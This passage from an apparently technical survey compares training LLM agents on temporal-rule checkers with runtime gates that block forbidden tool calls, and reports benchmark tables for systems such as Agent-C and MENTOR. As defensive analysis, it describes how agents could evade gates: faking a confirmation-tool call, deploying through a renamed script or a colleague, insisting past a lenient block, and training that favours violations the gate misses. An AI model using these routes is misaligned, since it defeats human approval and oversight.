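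When a violation occurs, its effect depends on the rest of the reward. If 15 runs earn 1 and the violating run earns 0, the violating run gets an advantage of about −3.9, which is a strong correction, and the others get about +0.26 each. But if a violation lowers the reward by 0.032, as in the AgentLTL example, and other factors give the group's rewards a standard deviation of 0.2, the violation lowers the run's advantage by only 0.16. A violating run with a correct answer could then easily get a positive advantage.

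A developer could collect violations over a long period and reuse them as rejected examples. In Yu's experiments, training on 28 pairs reduced violations by 41% compared with training on compliant successes alone. But stored violations show the mistakes of earlier versions of the agent, and the current version may make different ones. The developer could also build test situations that encourage frequent violations, though good behavior there may not carry over to ordinary work. A loss on the probability of the forbidden call, like the local loss for business processes, doesn't require any violations to occur.

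### Which call was the mistake?

GRPO gives every token of a run the same advantage, so one unapproved deployment among 300 calls makes all 300 less likely. Over many groups, the effects on harmless calls should cancel out because those calls appear in good runs as well as bad ones. This averaging is unreliable with only a handful of violating runs.

A rule checker can do better because it identifies the call that broke the rule. Yu tested the value of this information by cutting the rejected runs at a random point instead of at the forbidden call. The share of violating runs rose from 9.2% to 16.9%. This result is only suggestive because it comes from one training run of each kind and the confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero.

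The mistake may also come before the call that breaks the rule. The agent may deploy at step 280 because it misread a vague reply as an approval at step 40. Penalizing the deployment is still right, but it doesn't teach the agent to read replies more carefully. An agent can violate a strong until or a deadline by failing to act, so there may be no call to blame. A checker can detect that time has run out, but the agent could have made the missing call at any earlier step.

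None of these experiments trained an agent on runs of hundreds of calls. The reference traces for AgentLTL's training runs had at most eight calls, and the robot planners write short plans all at once. Evidence on safe agents is generally limited. In a review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

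### Triggers and deadlines

In a long run, the model's input may no longer include the event that activated a rule. Suppose a user says at step 5 that the agent must not email a certain client. By step 400, the software that runs the agent may have cut or summarized the early part of the conversation to fit the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. If the instruction is lost, the model's input is the same as if the user had never objected. The checker still has the complete log and penalizes an email to that client, so training can only make the model more reluctant to email anyone.

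The remedy, as with a robot policy, is to show the agent the automaton's state. A state such as "no approval since the last code change" fits on one line, which the software can add to the prompt before every call. A rule with variables needs a list, such as all the clients the agent must not contact, instead of a single state.

AgentLTL has a deadline condition, "B follows A within $k$ calls", but it checks only the first A. If the agent has to answer every alarm within five calls, the condition doesn't check any alarm after the first. It is also false if no alarm occurs, so the developer has to add "if there is an alarm".

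Counting calls is a poor substitute for measuring time, because one call may start a test suite that runs for two hours. An agent that has to report a problem within five calls could start that suite first and still meet the limit. AgentLTL's trace has no timestamps, and Elkoussy and Perez list timing among the things their rules don't yet cover. Signal temporal logic can express a limit of ten minutes, but to train on that limit, the agent would need to see a clock and the training environment would need realistic delays. If every tool responds instantly during training, the agent never misses a deadline, so it can't learn from the reward how to meet one.

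## Should a rule be trained in or enforced at run time?

After training on a policy checker's verdicts, Yu's agent still broke a policy in 10.3% of its runs. Runtime enforcement doesn't depend on the agent having learned the rule. A program, here called a *gate*, checks each action the agent proposes and blocks forbidden ones before they reach its tools. The gate needs no gradient and no access to the model's weights, which is useful because, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out, developers often can't fine-tune the large closed models that their agents run on.

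### Which rules can a gate enforce?

A gate sees only a *prefix* of the trace, meaning the steps so far plus the proposed call. It can be sure that a call breaks a rule only if nothing that happens later could repair the damage. Elkoussy and Perez therefore count a rule $\kappa$ as enforceable if it has a *bad prefix*:

$$\exists\,\tau_{\text{pre}}\ \ \forall\,\tau_{\text{ext}}:\quad \tau_{\text{pre}}\cdot\tau_{\text{ext}}\ \text{breaks}\ \kappa.$$

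A trace with a deployment before any approval is a bad prefix for "never deploy until a reviewer approves", since a later approval doesn't change the order. "A reviewer must eventually approve" has no bad prefix because the approval could always come at the next step, so this rule can't be refuted until the run ends.

| Rule | What a gate can do |
|---|---|
| Never X until Y (weak until) | Block every X before Y |
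| The same, but Y must happen (strong until) | Block every X before Y, but learn only at the end whether Y happened |
| B within five calls after A | Refuse the fifth call unless it is B |
| B within ten minutes after A | Refuse other calls, but the clock keeps running |
| Eventually Y | Refuse to let the agent finish before Y |

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the last option. Its gate treats ending the run as a tool call, "done", and blocks it while a duty is unfulfilled. For example, a travel-booking agent can't stop until it has booked the trip. The gate stops holding the run open after a preset number of calls, because keeping the agent running doesn't guarantee a booking. It also models the run as a game between the agent and its environment, and blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable.

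If the agent writes its whole plan in advance, a program can check "eventually" rules before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) translates an agent's plan into a finite-state machine and checks it with a model checker. One rule requires the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. If some path through the plan leaves a ticket open, the model checker returns that path, and the agent revises the plan. The translation assumes that a loop may stop after any number of iterations, so the checker can reject a safe plan.

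### How Agent-C checks a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a gate called Agent-C that works while the model is still writing its tool call. In one example, a shop's customer-service agent must identify the user (Y) before it looks up an order (X). The developer writes this as a "before" rule, which Agent-C translates into first-order logic:

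$$\forall t\ \big(\mathsf{call}_t = X\ \rightarrow\ \exists\,t' < t:\ \mathsf{call}_{t'} = Y\big).$$

This is a weak until. The full rule also requires the identification to have succeeded and the identified user to own the order, so identifying one customer doesn't give access to another customer's data.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types and looks up any facts the rules mention, such as who owns the order. It then adds the call to its log and passes the log and the rules to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Z3 checks whether any complete trace could begin with this log and satisfy every rule. If so, the tool runs. If Z3 finds that no such trace exists, or doesn't answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call.

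With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the tool's name and sample again from there. Providers of closed models don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so Agent-C must prompt those models again from the beginning. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the model's input for the next step.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and they added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In the table, *conformance* is the share of ordinary runs in which the agent followed the policy, and *utility* is the share in which it followed the policy and completed the task. *Harm* is the share of adversarial runs in which the agent broke the policy and did what the customer wanted.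 Each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and domain | Conformance | Utility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |
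| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |

The harm figures come from few tasks (29.4% is 5 out of 17). The gain in utility doesn't mean the agents got better at the tasks themselves, because a task completed by breaking the policy counts as a failure. Still, the gate clearly achieved compliance without making the agents useless, though it slowed them down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds instead of 333.

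*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, unguarded Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded ones executed none. Task success didn't change significantly when the gate returned the violated rule to the agent.

### What 100% conformance guarantees

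A gate that checks every call against the policy should score 100%, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. Kamath and colleagues prove that a run that ends normally has satisfied every rule. During the run, however, "compliant" means only that some continuation could still satisfy the rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent then stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state. Z3 also doesn't check whether the continuation is realistic, so a call can pass because of a possible future approval that no reviewer would give.

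The guarantee also depends on how the gate detects that Y has happened. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit confirmation, which a log of tool calls doesn't contain. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", to record that the customer agreed. Agent-C can verify that the agent called this tool before it changed a booking, but not that the customer said yes. An agent can still score 100% if it calls the tool after misreading a vague reply, or calls it without the customer's agreement to finish the task sooner.

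Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data it relies on. If the order's owner changes between the check and the call, Agent-C approves the call based on outdated data.

### After the gate says no

A refusal doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of handling violations of the AgentLTL rules, using seven models that had not trained on those rules. *Block-and-warn* refuses the call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* has no override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score over 360 runs per model and setting.

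| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models. Soft-block was the worst setting for Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. (The paper's text gives the number of such models as four, but its results show three.) Stricter enforcement can lower compliance because many AgentLTL rules require the agent to make certain calls, which it can't do once its run has ended.

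The more lenient setting removes the guarantee, because an agent can override the gate by insisting. The models rarely did so, but an agent trained to complete its task might learn to insist every time. The override is therefore unsuitable for a rule meant to be absolute.

MENTOR's gate also suggests the next step. If the travel agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the gate blocks the booking and returns a message that specifies the missing distance check, with the right cities filled in. On one set of workplace tasks, the model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts at 51% of the tasks without a gate, 62% with AgentSpec, an earlier gate that gives no such guidance, and 72% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues observed that agents under the other gates often kept repeating the same blocked call.

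*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes that earlier gate. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a substitute action. Asking the user suits an approval rule, because the gate then gets Y directly from the user instead of relying on the agent's report. In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec prevented every dangerous task in ten categories, such as pouring water over a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

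### Steering a robot before the deadline

A gate can enforce "eventually" much earlier if the rule has a deadline and the gate can predict where each action leads. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, March 2026) does this by adjusting the probabilities of the model's next action without changing its parameters.

Besides the foundation model, the method needs a backup policy that can satisfy the STL rule on its own. At every step, a program simulates what would happen if the robot took each possible action and then followed the backup policy to the end of the rule's horizon. Let $S_t$ be the set of actions for which the resulting trajectory has positive robustness. The method gives every other action a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

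$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{a' \in S_t}\pi(a')} \quad \text{for } a \in S_t.$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to moving forward, 0.3 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right, but moving forward would leave too little time to reach the charger. The method sets the probability of moving forward to 0 and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the distributions that avoid the forbidden action, this one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$, where 0.4 is the total probability that the model originally gave to the permitted actions. The smaller that probability is, the more the method distorts the model's behavior.

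In one simulated house, a robot had to find an alarm clock while following a rule that contained a strong until, which required it to check the stove before docking at its charger. The rule also required it to dock within 150 steps and stay out of the bathroom. Without the rule, the robot went straight to the bedroom and found a clock there, but under the rule it checked the stove and docked before finding the clock.

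The main test required a robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while it looked for a laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray tried three foundation models with two backup policies, one of them trained with TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times. The unmodified models had no information about the rule and never satisfied it. With the method, all of them satisfied it in every run. The table shows how often the robot also found the laptop.

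| Foundation model | Unmodified | Backup trained with another reward method | Backup trained with TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC lost the most, probably because it learned only by imitation and does badly in places its demonstrations didn't cover. The choice of backup policy also matters, because the method forbids any action that policy can't recover from, even if a better one could.

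The proof that the robot always satisfies the rule assumes that the simulation predicts its movements exactly and that the backup policy succeeds from the starting point. Both assumptions held in these tests, where the robot was a point moving through a known floor plan. A real robot's wheels slip, so the simulation would not predict its movements exactly. If no action seems to lead to success any more, the method follows the backup policy, with no guarantee that the robot will satisfy the rule.

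### What a gate leaves undone

A gate can enforce a rule and still cause damage. Suppose a coding agent takes the old version of a website offline and then tries to deploy the new one without approval. The gate blocks the deployment, so the agent has kept the rule, but the site is down. Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking or stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and they tested their gates only where nobody had to undo anything. The developer could also require approval before the agent takes the site offline, or check the whole plan in advance, as CaMeLoT does.

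A gate also checks only the actions routed through it. It may miss a script that deploys the code under a harmless name, or an email asking a colleague to deploy it. MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues don't consider it suitable for agents that talk with users. Some failures also break no rule about order. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows every required sequence of tools when it edits code, but never establishes that the code needs changing.

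Training can influence behavior in these places. An agent that has learned to wait for approval may also refrain from asking a colleague to deploy, and may keep the habit on systems that have no gate, but neither is guaranteed. Training can also suppress behavior that the rule allows. Yu's agent, for example, almost stopped making legitimate payments, which a gate would let through.

Run-time enforcement is clearly better for a rule like "never deploy until a reviewer approves" when deployments go through one tool and approvals leave a record that the agent can't write. The case for training is strongest when the forbidden action can take many forms or when the agent itself has to bring about the condition that permits it.

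### Using both

Training and run-time enforcement can use the same policy checker. Yu took a checker originally used as a runtime gate and reused it, unchanged, to supply training data. A gate in daily use also collects the rare forbidden calls that are otherwise hard to find for training.

It is less clear how much safety this adds. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in 10% of its runs and the gate misses one attempt in twenty, so 0.5% of runs end in a violation. The gate's records contain only the attempts it caught. Training on them could eliminate those attempts, which would save time and prevent failed tasks, but the 0.5% rate would fall only if the agent also learned to avoid violations the gate can't recognize. The rate could even rise, because training that penalizes only blocked calls can favor violations the gate doesn't catch, just as training can favor violations that a labeller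 misses.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of training alone, a gate alone, and both together under the same temporal rule. Elkoussy and Perez came close by testing their gates on seven models and training an eighth, but they don't report how the trained model behaves behind a gate.

Other researchers apply learning to the gate instead of the agent. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes training a separate guard model to judge tool calls, which leaves the agent's weights unchanged but brings back the errors of a learned labeller. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), a language model analyzes finished runs and writes new LTL rules, such as "if the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it must not craft another". A program then enforces these rules on later actions. On 100 household tasks, this raised the completion rate by 25% compared with the same planner without the rules.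 LogicGuard drops a rule that blocks the agent too often. This is sensible for the pickaxe rule, but a ban on unapproved deployments would have to be exempt, because an agent could otherwise remove the ban by repeatedly attempting to deploy without approval.
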